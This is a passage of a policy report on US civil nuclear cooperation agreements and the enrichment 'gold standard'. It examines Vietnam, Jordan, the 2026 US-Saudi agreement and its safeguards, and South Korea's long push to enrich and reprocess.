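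The agreement with Vietnam, signed on May 6, 2014, has no equivalent of Article 7. In his message to Congress, in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2014), Obama wrote that Vietnam had affirmed that it "does not intend to seek to acquire sensitive fuel cycle capabilities" and "will rely upon the international market" for fuel. He called this a "political commitment", which Vietnam had reaffirmed in the preamble. He also pointed to the binding US consent rights over American material, which the law already required. Vietnam could still build a plant with its own machines and uranium without breaching the agreement, though it would be breaking its political commitment.

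The same administration had judged this sort of pledge inadequate five years earlier. The agreement the UAE signed in January 2009 also put its renunciation in the preamble, and critics in Congress complained that it might not be binding there, according to Arms Control Today. Article 7 of the renegotiated agreement addressed that complaint. Vietnam's agreement had roughly the terms the UAE had accepted before Obama's officials reopened the talks.

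Vietnam could turn to other suppliers because it had nuclear cooperation agreements with Russia, France, China, South Korea, Japan and Canada. Russia was to build the first two reactors, finance most of the cost, supply the fuel and take it back once used. Japan had offered cheap loans for a second plant. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Vietnam's plans would probably not suffer much without an American agreement. The United States still had some leverage, because the Japanese and South Korean designs on offer derived from American ones and might have needed US export licences. Vietnam also wanted American help against Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and in December 2013 Secretary of State John Kerry announced $18 million in maritime aid, including five patrol boats. But American officials wanted the security relationship too, and refusing a nuclear agreement would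 have damaged it.

Like Taiwan, Vietnam said it had no interest in enriching uranium. The director of its atomic energy institute, Vuong Huu Tan, ruled it out, and Countryman testified that Vietnam's planned reactors were too few to justify an enrichment plant. Corker asked why the Vietnamese would not sign a binding promise to buy their fuel if they were willing to buy it anyway. Countryman answered in general terms that many countries would rather have no agreement than "renounce forever a theoretical right".

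In Arms Control Today's *U.S., Vietnam Initial Civil Nuclear Pact*, a State Department official said that a political commitment was enough for Vietnam because it had neither the intent nor the capability to enrich. The UAE also lacked the capability in 2009, so that explanation does not account for the two countries' different terms. A House staffer briefed on the text pointed out that Vietnam could change its mind and that the decision was "100 percent up to them".

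Officials did get other things from Vietnam. During the negotiations, Vietnam brought an Additional Protocol into force, removed the last of its highly enriched uranium and tightened its rules on physical protection. The month the agreement was signed, after previously declining, it joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept weapons shipments. Countryman credited the talks with some of these steps, although Vietnam had signed the protocol in 2007, before the talks began.

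American reactor makers have gained little so far. Vietnam paused its nuclear programme in 2016 and revived it in 2024, and the state company Rosatom is again due to build the first plant, with two Russian reactors (Rosatom, *Vietnam Embraces Atoms*, 2026).

### Jordan

Reliance on the United States was not enough to make Jordan renounce enrichment. Jordan receives large sums in American aid every year and depends on American military support, but its nuclear programme did not depend on American suppliers. In October 2013, while talks with Washington were still open, Jordan chose Russia to build two power reactors, and South Korean companies were already building its research reactor. Jordan abandoned the Russian project in 2018 because of its cost, so the lack of an American agreement has not kept it from finishing any plant.

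Jordan objected to unequal treatment. Khaled Toukan, who ran its atomic energy commission, argued in 2010 that no one should impose restrictions beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty on particular countries or regions. Corker suggested that Jordan might want to discuss enrichment because it has uranium deposits, though he doubted that enrichment would make financial sense. The deposits may also have made equal treatment matter more to Jordan than to a country that imports all its uranium.

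Vietnam's solution was also harder to offer Jordan, because the UAE's equal-terms clause would have entitled the UAE to ask for talks on changing its own terms if Jordan got easier ones. A 2012 New York Times editorial that Corker quoted at the hearing had raised this problem, but overstated it by saying the UAE could "renegotiate its deal". The United States faced no comparable constraint in Asia.

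At the hearing, the committee's Democratic chairman, Robert Menendez, asked whether there was one standard for the Middle East and another for East Asia. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, replied, "There are different tools. The standard is always the same." In practice, officials asked more of Middle Eastern states than of Vietnam. In Jordan's case they got less, because without an agreement the United States does not have even consent rights.

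### "Case by case"

In late 2010 the Obama administration began reviewing whether to require the UAE's terms of every new partner. On January 10, 2012, Poneman and Ellen Tauscher, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the leaders of the relevant congressional committees in a letter that it would not. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Congressional debate over terms of future 123 agreements*, they said the United States would negotiate "on the basis of a case-by-case review". They added that negotiators meeting the Vietnamese that month would present "a spectrum of options" on enrichment and reprocessing.

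Supporters of the standard called the decision an "unfortunate reversal of policy" in a letter to Obama published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group. That goes a little too far, because although Obama had raised expectations by recommending the UAE agreement as a model for its region, the administration had not promised to hold every country to the same terms. The review continued, and in December 2013 officials announced the same conclusion.

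The following month Poneman and Countryman defended it before the Senate committee. They argued that the United States could no longer dictate terms. In 1969 it had supplied all the enriched uranium traded outside the communist world, but by 2008 its share of the market was about 10 percent. A buyer that disliked American conditions could go to France or Russia, and Washington would then have no consent rights. Poneman warned that a perfect policy covering "zero percent of the market would be a perfect failure". He also thought that asking countries to give up enrichment could backfire, because foreign officials had complained to him that no one in their governments had wanted to enrich until the Americans raised the subject.

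Corker had already complained, in his opening statement, that asking some partners but not others to renounce enrichment signalled that the gold standard was "actually no standard at all". He wanted negotiators at least to begin every negotiation by asking for it. Countryman said only that negotiators analysed each country separately, weighing its regional situation, the threats it perceived and its record. Menendez was more troubled that the interim nuclear deal of November 2013 let Iran, an adversary, go on enriching, at least for the time being, while the UAE, an ally, could not. Countryman answered, correctly, that the Iran talks were meant to shrink a dangerous programme and would not supply it with anything, but this did not help diplomats trying to persuade Jordan.

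Corker also suggested shorter agreements, perhaps of ten years, for governments unwilling to give up enrichment forever. Poneman generally preferred long agreements because they kept American controls in place, but he agreed that a government might renounce enrichment more readily if it could revisit the decision in ten years. Neither the Taiwan agreement nor the Vietnam agreement has such a provision.

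### The bills, and the agreements since 2023

Some members of Congress tried to make the standard law. In 2011 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill by Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Florida Republican, to tighten the conditions for 123 agreements, but the full House never voted on it. In December 2013 she and Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 3766. It would have given Congress a stronger say over any agreement that lacked certain provisions, including a pledge not to enrich or reprocess. Corker suggested a similar approach. Presidents could still have negotiated agreements without the gold standard, but Congress would have had to vote to approve them. Agreements that met the standard would have gone through as before.

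None of these proposals became law. Both the administration and the industry opposed them. Marvin Fertel, president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, told the Senate committee that he opposed new conditions that buyers would reject and rival suppliers would not impose. Even critics of the administration were reluctant to block an actual agreement. Menendez, who had questioned officials about Vietnam in January 2014, introduced a resolution in May to approve the agreement with Vietnam. The Senate passed the resolution in July. The House did not act, but the agreement took effect that October.

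The United States has since signed 30-year agreements with the Philippines (2023), Singapore (2024) and Thailand (2025). Kerr and Nikitin report no binding renunciation or requirement to adopt the Additional Protocol in any of the three. They write that both provisions appear only in the UAE agreement, which is wrong about Taiwan. The entries below for these three countries, and the protocol entry for Vietnam, are therefore less certain than those based on an agreement's own text. All four countries have a protocol in force, so requiring one would have changed little.

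| Country | Year signed | Binding renunciation? | Additional Protocol required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2009 | Yes | Yes, before any exports |
| Taiwan | 2013 | Yes | Yes, its measures (Taiwan cannot sign one itself) |
| Vietnam | 2014 | No, a political commitment | No, but in force |
| Philippines | 2023 | No | No, but in force |
| Singapore | 2024 | No | No, but in force |
| Thailand | 2025 | No | No, but in force |
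| Saudi Arabia | 2026 | No | No |
| Jordan | No agreement | – | – |

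## Saudi Arabia: from refusal to the 2026 agreement

In 2008 Saudi Arabia informally promised the United States, much as the UAE did, that it would do without sensitive nuclear technologies. It then refused for more than a decade to make the promise binding. The 123 agreement it signed in July 2026 does not renounce enrichment or require an Additional Protocol, and it commits the two governments to a joint study of enrichment covering both countries. In early December the agreement was still before Congress and not in force. President Trump had meanwhile announced that Saudi Arabia would not enrich uranium and would have to recognise Israel, but neither condition appears in the text.

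### Why Riyadh would not give up enrichment

The Saudi government approved a national atomic energy plan in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association, the plan included two large reactors, investment in smaller ones and exploration of domestic fuel production. A Saudi state company has since asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean suppliers to bid for the first two reactors, of 1,400 megawatts each, at Duwaiheen, near the border with Qatar and the UAE. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", from yellowcake to finished reactor fuel, for its own use and for export.

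The commercial case for enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia is weak. The country has no power reactor, and its one research reactor, an Argentine design, is complete but has no fuel. A joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine and listed others only as inferred. By the rule of thumb used above for the UAE, the two planned reactors would need about 392,000 SWU a year. A plant built to meet that demand would be small by commercial standards, so its fuel would probably cost more than imported fuel. The plant could also enrich enough uranium for about 73 bombs a year.

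Saudi leaders have talked openly about getting nuclear weapons if Iran does. The Arms Control Association traces their vows to match Iran's capabilities back to 2011. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that his country did not want a nuclear bomb but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, repeated the point that June. In 2022 Prince Faisal bin Farhan, by then foreign minister, said that if Iran got an operational weapon, "all bets are off".

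These threats are conditional, and there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the threats affect how other governments see a Saudi enrichment plant. A country with a commercial plant might be able to build a bomb in response to an Iranian one within weeks or months, rather than the many years it would need without centrifuges. Unless he got a weapon from someone else, the crown prince probably could not carry out his threat without enrichment.

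The government was also slow to open its programme to inspectors. For years it relied on a small quantities protocol, which exempts a country from most safeguards procedures and which the UAE had agreed to give up in 2009. Despite repeated requests from the IAEA, Saudi Arabia moved to full safeguards only in 2024.

### A decade of stalled talks

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear risks, American negotiators insisted on a legally binding renunciation of uranium enrichment from Saudi Arabia and Jordan, and talks with both countries bogged down. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wrote in *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal* (2026) that the first Trump administration also wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the gold standard and an Additional Protocol.

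The Biden administration looked for ways around the Saudi objections, according to Menton's (2026) Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. It had another reason to want a deal. Saudi Arabia had made nuclear cooperation one of its conditions for normal relations with Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*. Diplomats thought the Saudis were close to recognising Israel in 2023, but the war in Gaza began that October, and Saudi Arabia has since demanded an irreversible path to a Palestinian state first.

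Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, and Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to forgo enrichment and reprocessing and to have an Additional Protocol in place before any nuclear deal. The bill did not pass, and Congress settled for the weaker rule in the 2020 defence authorisation act, which lets a president do without the protocol after sending a report to justify it. By 2026 Rubio was secretary of state, and he and the energy secretary signed the memorandum to Trump on an agreement that met neither of his bill's conditions and that Markey was trying to block.

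The deadlock broke during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, when the two governments signed a declaration on nuclear cooperation on November 18 that made American companies Saudi Arabia's "partners of choice". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) presented it as part of a package that also included a memorandum on AI, cooperation on critical minerals and a Saudi promise to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States. The Arms Control Association reported that Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, each responded that any agreement should meet the gold standard.

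Later that month the administration sent Congress the report that the 2020 act requires, proposing a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. The agreement would cover the "most proliferation-sensitive areas of potential nuclear cooperation", which officials said included enrichment and reprocessing, according to PBS News' *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment*. They also blamed earlier "inaction and indecision" for letting competitors get ahead of American industry. So eight months before the signing, the administration had given up the protocol and signalled that enrichment was possible. One House member complained in a floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record, that Democrats got no notice until February.

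### What the text allows

Trump formally approved the agreement in a determination dated July 16, 2026 (Office of the Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on July 20 and Prince Abdulaziz signed it on July 22, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). The House printed it as House Document 119-191.

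The agreement runs for 30 years and lets American companies sell reactors, equipment and low-enriched fuel to Saudi Arabia. It contains the consent rights that section 123 requires, so the Saudis may not reprocess US-linked spent fuel without American approval. It does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and it rules out transfers of "restricted data", a legal category of nuclear secrets that Menton presumes includes enrichment technology.

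The agreement's procedure for enrichment, which the Arms Control Association quotes, is unusual. Before anyone may enrich uranium covered by the agreement, the two governments must complete a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study, which begins when the agreement takes effect, and then consent in writing. Officials will look for ways to make enrichment commercially viable in both countries, including American technologies that companies could develop in the United States and then deploy in Saudi Arabia. They must also consider the proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could inspect the result.

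A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, compared with the 3.67 percent allowed to Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. The limit could rise to 20 percent if the two governments completed a second joint study, on the more highly enriched fuel that some advanced reactors need. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to make weapons-grade material.

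US consent to Saudi enrichment still depends on a later written agreement, although Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* reported that Trump had already given it "upfront". The same article says American firms would build a plant only if the study justifies one, but the actual condition is looser. As worded, permission depends on the two governments completing the study, whatever it concludes, so they could agree to enrichment even if their own experts found that it made no commercial sense.

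If the agreement takes effect in late December 2026, the study will end in late December 2028, a few weeks before Trump's term does. Trump could then give the written agreement or leave the decision to the next president. Wright has said there is "no reason in the near term" to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. Menton finds it hard to imagine a different conclusion from the study, and suspects that it mainly postpones the argument. If so, the Saudis have won acceptance of enrichment in principle but no plant. That may have been most of what they wanted, since they had refused for ten years to sign away the option.

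The procedure covers only uranium that the United States supplied or that someone processed with American equipment. Saudi Arabia has not promised to refrain from enriching its own uranium with another country's machines. Article 7 of the UAE agreement does contain that promise. The closest the published Saudi text comes to a restriction is a commercial clause in which Saudi Arabia "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and "all other aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle". These suppliers are mostly companies that hold or have applied for American nuclear licences, or that have Energy Department funding or authorisation, but the two governments can add others in writing. Buying centrifuges from anyone else might breach that clause, but it is less clear that developing them at home would.

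### Inspectors and the site near al Uyaynah

The bilateral safeguards agreement, which the ministers signed alongside the main one, assigns inspections to the IAEA, so the agency's Board of Governors must approve it. The two countries cannot begin any nuclear cooperation until the safeguards agreement is in place. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has spoken of "added layers of very stringent verification".

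For the places it covers, that description is fair. Saudi Arabia has 180 days to give the agency a list of covered sites, with the use and contents of each building, and a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. It must update this information every year. Inspectors may come on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and may take environmental samples. The notice periods match those in the model Additional Protocol.

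A covered site, however, is a place where Saudi Arabia carries out nuclear work under its agreement with the United States. Any enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under that agreement must happen at a covered site. A centrifuge workshop with no American connection would not qualify. The Arms Control Association interprets the term as also excluding any uranium mine or mill that the Saudis ran alone, so the agency might not know how much ore the country had stockpiled.

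Press reports have described a possible undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah. American officials noted in the proliferation assessment sent to Congress that the Saudi government had declined to comment on the reports. The reports do not establish that anything nuclear is there, but satellite images or a tip could give the IAEA reason to suspect centrifuge work at the site.

If Saudi Arabia had an Additional Protocol, inspectors could question the government and, if the answers were unsatisfactory, ask to enter the site and take swipe samples. If the government could not let them in, it would have to make every reasonable effort to meet their requirements at a nearby location or by other means. A flat refusal would breach a legal duty, and the agency's board could report it to the UN Security Council.

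Under the bilateral agreement, inspectors could demand access only to covered sites. If such a visit did not resolve their question, the United States and Saudi Arabia would "immediately consult with the Agency on the appropriate procedures and means" to resolve it. The Saudis could take part in those consultations and still refuse inspectors access to al Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association thinks the text probably allows this, and the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies is more certain of it in its brief *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). Menton considers the question unsettled until the two sides write the implementing arrangements.

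The IAEA's one other option would be to request a special inspection at an undeclared place. Ordinary safeguards agreements allow this, but the agency has hardly ever done it. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington could apply pressure that inspectors cannot, by threatening to withhold fuel and parts until the Saudis opened the site, but an American president would have to be willing to do that to an ally.

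Wright defended the arrangement by claiming that only two US nuclear partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. Menton points out that all but two partners, Argentina and Brazil, have adopted it. Wright seems to have confused the protocol with the gold standard, which only the UAE and Taiwan have accepted.

### The black-box plant and the ten-year wait

Two of the most discussed features of the deal appear in press reports but not in the published text. One is a "black-box" plant, which an American company would build and run on Saudi soil while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The other, reported by the Wall Street Journal, is that Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner, if the study does not support an American-built plant.

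The details may be in the agreement's two confidential side letters, one of which reportedly deals with the preference for American suppliers. Sherman, who read the classified material, said it included a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" and argued that Congress had therefore not received the whole agreement. FDD thinks the two governments would negotiate black-box terms separately, "if at all".

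The ten-year wait that critics call a loophole could instead be a restriction. Apart from the suppliers clause, nothing in the published text stops Saudi Arabia from enriching now with non-American technology. If a side letter does require the wait, Saudi Arabia would be temporarily giving up enrichment, on terms close to the ten-year agreements Senator Corker suggested in 2014. That commitment would be weaker than the UAE's and stronger than Vietnam's. Its weakness is that once the ten years end, a Saudi plant built in the late 2030s with home-made or foreign centrifuges would presumably fall outside the bilateral safeguards agreement, and inspectors would have only ordinary safeguards unless the supplier insisted on more.

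A black-box plant would have a precedent. The main commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico, uses European centrifuges on similar terms. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, so nobody feared that it would take over the plant to make them. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box.

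It is also unclear which enrichment technology a black-box plant would use. American companies have little enrichment capacity, and US law will end imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028. A plant in Saudi Arabia would compete for engineers and machines with the effort to rebuild enrichment in the United States.

Information about the centrifuges could leak even if no Saudi entered the hall. Saudi officials will take part in the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator would need to know something about the plant to license it, and Saudi Arabia would have to describe it to the IAEA. Such leaks would probably not be enough for Saudi Arabia to copy a modern centrifuge, which depends on materials and manufacturing skill as much as on drawings, but they could shorten a national programme.

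Seizure is the more serious risk, because a government that takes over a working plant does not need to know how to build one. A plant sized for the two planned reactors could in theory do the enrichment work for a bomb in about five days starting from natural uranium, or in under two days starting from reactor fuel. In practice it would take far longer, because the government would have to re-pipe the machines and run them without the people who built them. The operator might also design the machines to fail without its control systems. Since a seizure would be obvious at once, the danger depends mostly on how quickly the United States would act against a partner with which it had just broken, perhaps in the middle of a war. The Arms Control Association wants Congress to ask how the administration would protect the plant in those circumstances.

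Sherman cites Iran as a reason to take the risk seriously. The United States gave the Shah's government nuclear technology, which the Islamic Republic inherited after the 1979 revolution. The comparison is inexact because Iran inherited an American research reactor and got its centrifuge designs later, from the Khan network, whereas a new government in Riyadh would inherit the centrifuges themselves.

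### Suppliers, influence and precedent

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership" that gives American companies access to the Saudi market and serves non-proliferation. Westinghouse is expected to supply its AP1000 reactor in a project worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Gardner's *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). Two Canadian companies own Westinghouse, though much of the work would go to American suppliers. The deal would shut out other foreign competitors, according to newspaper reports summarised in Al Manassa's *Trump approves nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

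Officials add that if the United States insists on the gold standard, Saudi Arabia will go elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *US reaches nuclear power deal* (2026) notes that the Saudis have long said they could turn to China or Russia. Chinese and Russian sellers do not usually ask for the same assurances. American reactors come with consent rights over the spent fuel, American engineers on site, and decades of fuel and parts that Washington could withhold. Menton also concedes to the deal's supporters that the gold standard is a misleading yardstick when only two of the 26 US agreements now in force meet it.

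The agreement does not guarantee sales. The Bush administration made similar promises about exports before India's agreement took effect in 2008, but no American company has yet sold India a reactor. Saudi Arabia already has other bidders, and nobody outside the two governments knows how firmly it has committed to American suppliers.

The threat to turn to China or Russia is also more persuasive for reactors than for enrichment. FDD found no public evidence that either country had offered the Saudis an enrichment or conversion plant. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines discourage such sales to a state without an Additional Protocol. Rosatom also prefers to sell a reactor together with fuel for its whole life, and a Saudi enrichment plant would reduce demand for that fuel. If the kingdom had bought Russian reactors, the United States would have lost its consent rights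 and its contracts, but the Saudis would probably have had to develop their own centrifuges. The administration has a reasonable case for selling reactors without the gold standard, as it does elsewhere, but it has not publicly explained why the sale also needed a path to American enrichment technology.

The best argument for allowing an enrichment plant is probably that Riyadh would not sign without one, and that a plant run by Americans is better than one run by Saudis. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation* notes that Iran attacked most of its neighbours in 2026 and is likely to come out of the war with its nuclear ambitions and expertise intact, which will lead its neighbours to consider deterrents of their own. If Saudi Arabia is going to want enrichment anyway, having Americans at the plant has some benefit. But the agreement, at least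 in its public text, does not oblige the Saudis to choose the American plant over their own.

Critics worry at least as much about what other governments will ask for. In an Associated Press story carried by the Altoona Mirror (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the deal "a revolutionary new approach" because the United States was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the usual oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks why the Emiratis, or the next buyer, should accept stricter terms than Saudi Arabia. FDD says Turkey and Egypt might follow, and warns that Russia and China could add enrichment to their own offers.

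Menton thinks the Saudi terms may be hard for other countries to copy, since Washington might not accept a bilateral safeguards agreement from a country that also buys from other suppliers. The UAE's agreement has a clause that entitles it to ask about equal terms, and South Korea was already negotiating over enrichment before the Saudis signed. Weaker inspection may be the easier concession for other countries to claim. Nearly every US partner has accepted the Additional Protocol, but a new partner could now point to an exception that the United States proposed.

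### The effect on talks with Iran

Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, although the Saudi agreement could allow Washington to approve enrichment in Saudi Arabia after two years. Iranian negotiators have long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face, and the Arms Control Association expects them to use the Saudi terms to resist both a long suspension and an Additional Protocol. Republican Senator John Barrasso thinks the deal could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment, and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy said it might push Iran closer to a weapon.

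Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors, and no one has shown that Saudi Arabia has done the same. That difference justifies different terms, but it is unlikely to persuade Iran, and it is an odd reason to exempt Saudi Arabia from the inspections that would confirm its record. According to FDD, the proliferation assessment does not explain how Washington would restrain Iranian enrichment after allowing it in Saudi Arabia.

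Progress on either issue could also help with the other. Saudi leaders have tied their plans to Iran's, and enrichment under the agreement needs American consent, so the United States could offer to withhold that consent for as long as Iran stopped enriching. No official has publicly proposed this.

A Saudi plant would also be a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* describes missile and rocket attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure that American officials attributed to Iran or groups it backs. The United States and Israel have bombed Iran's own enrichment plants, which would give Iran a motive to retaliate in kind.

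### Trump's conditions, and the vote in Congress

On July 23, the day after announcing the deal, Trump posted that it was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE, Bahrain and other states recognised Israel. He also wrote, "There will be no enrichment of material!" The US ambassador to the United Nations, Michael Waltz, repeated the claim about enrichment, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026). *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, called the result "quantum uncertainty".

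Trump can make the statement about enrichment partly true while in office by refusing American consent, which requires a written agreement. But his refusal would not bind the next president or stop the Saudis from enriching without American material or equipment. A country that has made a binding promise not to enrich, like the UAE, remains bound even if a new president takes a different view.

Under Biden, the Saudis wanted nuclear cooperation as part of a deal to recognise Israel. Trump signed the nuclear agreement first and then made recognition a condition. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, welcomed the demand, and the Saudi government did not publicly respond to it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that Riyadh would wait for Trump to give way.

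The administration sent the agreement to Congress on August 24 without either condition. Some accounts give other dates, such as July 24 in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI). But the president's letter is dated August 24, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists the agreement among the communications that the House referred to committee on August 27. An official told Gardner that the agreement would still move forward only if Saudi Arabia joined the accords. Henry Sokolski, head of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, replied that by starting the review, Trump had made it possible for the deal to go through without recognition or a ban on enrichment.

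Trump may have one more chance to hold back the Saudi agreement. The UAE's agreement took effect two months after its review ended, when the governments exchanged diplomatic notes. If the Saudi agreement works the same way, the president could delay the American note. A longer delay would cost Westinghouse more and give the Saudis more time to talk to other bidders.

House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). On October 15, Markey and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced one in the Senate (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). Such resolutions get expedited treatment, so the Senate's Republican leaders could not simply ignore it. Some Republicans had doubts too. John Kennedy of Louisiana said in July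 that he was not comfortable with the agreement, but added, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway."

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections on November 3, but the new Congress does not meet until January. If the old Congress had adjourned for good before the 90 days of session ran out, the count would have restarted under a Democratic majority. Ninety calendar days from August 24 ended on November 22, but long adjournments do not count toward the 90 days, and on December 3 AGSI still expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

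On December 1, Merkley and Markey told reporters they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next on a resolution to block the pact, which they called "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). No result was public by December 5. Even if the resolution passed both chambers, it was unlikely to survive a veto by Trump.

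The new Congress will have more room to interfere with exports than with the agreement. It could require Saudi Arabia to adopt an Additional Protocol before any American company ships a reactor, as an earlier Congress attached conditions to nuclear trade with China. Trump could veto this requirement as well, unless the Democrats put it into a defence or spending bill that he needed to sign.

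## South Korea: the long campaign to enrich and reprocess

Unlike Saudi Arabia, South Korea has an established nuclear industry and an Additional Protocol, in force since 2004. Its 26 power reactors supply nearly 30 percent of its electricity, and its companies build reactors abroad, including the four at Barakah. But it has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, and its governments have been asking the United States for years to allow both. Nothing in its 123 agreement resembles the UAE's Article 7. The obstacles are US consent rights, a promise South Korea once made to North Korea, and its reliance on the United States, which has long opposed the idea.

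### From a French plant to the Joint Declaration

The two countries began cooperating on nuclear energy in 1956. They signed the agreement behind the current dispute in 1972 and amended it in 1974, so sources differ on its date. Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, writes that South Korea agreed in it to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, which is probably an overstatement. According to Kim and Hibbs (2015), in *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means*, the restriction common to all US agreements of this kind is the need for American consent. The difference hardly mattered because South Korea depended on American nuclear technology.

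In the same years President Park Chung-hee was exploring a nuclear weapons programme. He feared that American troops would leave the peninsula, and one of the two US divisions there did leave in 1971. His government tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) describes how Washington used continued technical cooperation as leverage, and South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Seoul dropped the French plan in January 1976, after American officials had put at risk the US loans for its next power reactor and the wider security relationship.

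In the 1992 Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, North and South Korea each promised not to possess "nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". This is close to what the gold standard requires, and it came 17 years before the UAE's agreement. But South Korea made the promise to the North, not to the United States, and neither side ever inspected the other. The North went on separating plutonium, showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant in 2010, and said in 2013 that the declaration was void.

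The South has never formally withdrawn from the declaration. Orta writes that American officials still cited it as a reason for refusing Seoul in the early 2010s, because they wanted to keep its terms intact in case the North returned to disarmament talks. That reason has weakened as the North's arsenal has grown, though a South Korean enrichment plant would make it harder to ask the North to close its own.

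In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear experiments it had never reported. Scientists at the state atomic research institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, and in 1982 others had separated less than a gram of plutonium. These quantities were more than ten thousand times too small for a bomb, and the government said it had not authorised the work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Critics of South Korean enrichment can cite the experiments, though supporters can answer that the protocol brought them to light, which could not have happened without one.

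### The 2015 agreement

The old agreement was due to expire in March 2014, and because it predated a stricter US law of 1978, the two governments had to write a new agreement. Talks began in October 2010 and went so slowly that negotiators extended the old agreement by two years. South Korea wanted advance consent to enrich and reprocess, and the United States refused. But it did not ask South Korea for the gold standard either, according to Kim and Hibbs, and Seoul would almost certainly have turned it down.

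The new agreement took effect on November 25, 2015, and runs for 20 years, with a possible five-year extension. It mostly postponed the decision on enrichment and reprocessing. Robert Einhorn, who had led the American negotiators, described the US position in 2013 as "not now" rather than "no, never".

The agreement set up a high-level commission of officials from both countries to look for "appropriate options" for enrichment. If the commission found one that both governments accepted, South Korea could enrich American uranium to below 20 percent. For spent fuel, the two governments would rely on a ten-year joint study, begun in 2011, that covered a technique called pyroprocessing.

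Conventional reprocessing uses acid and yields nearly pure plutonium. Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and electric current instead. Operators first turn the oxide fuel into metal, a step called electroreduction, and then pass a current through the salt so that most of the uranium collects on an electrode. The plutonium comes out mixed with other heavy radioactive elements. The mixture could fuel fast reactors, which South Korea does not have. South Korean scientists argued that pyroprocessing was resistant to misuse and did not count as reprocessing. The Bush administration concluded that it was reprocessing, because changes to the technology could readily yield weapons-grade plutonium, and the Obama administration took the same view.

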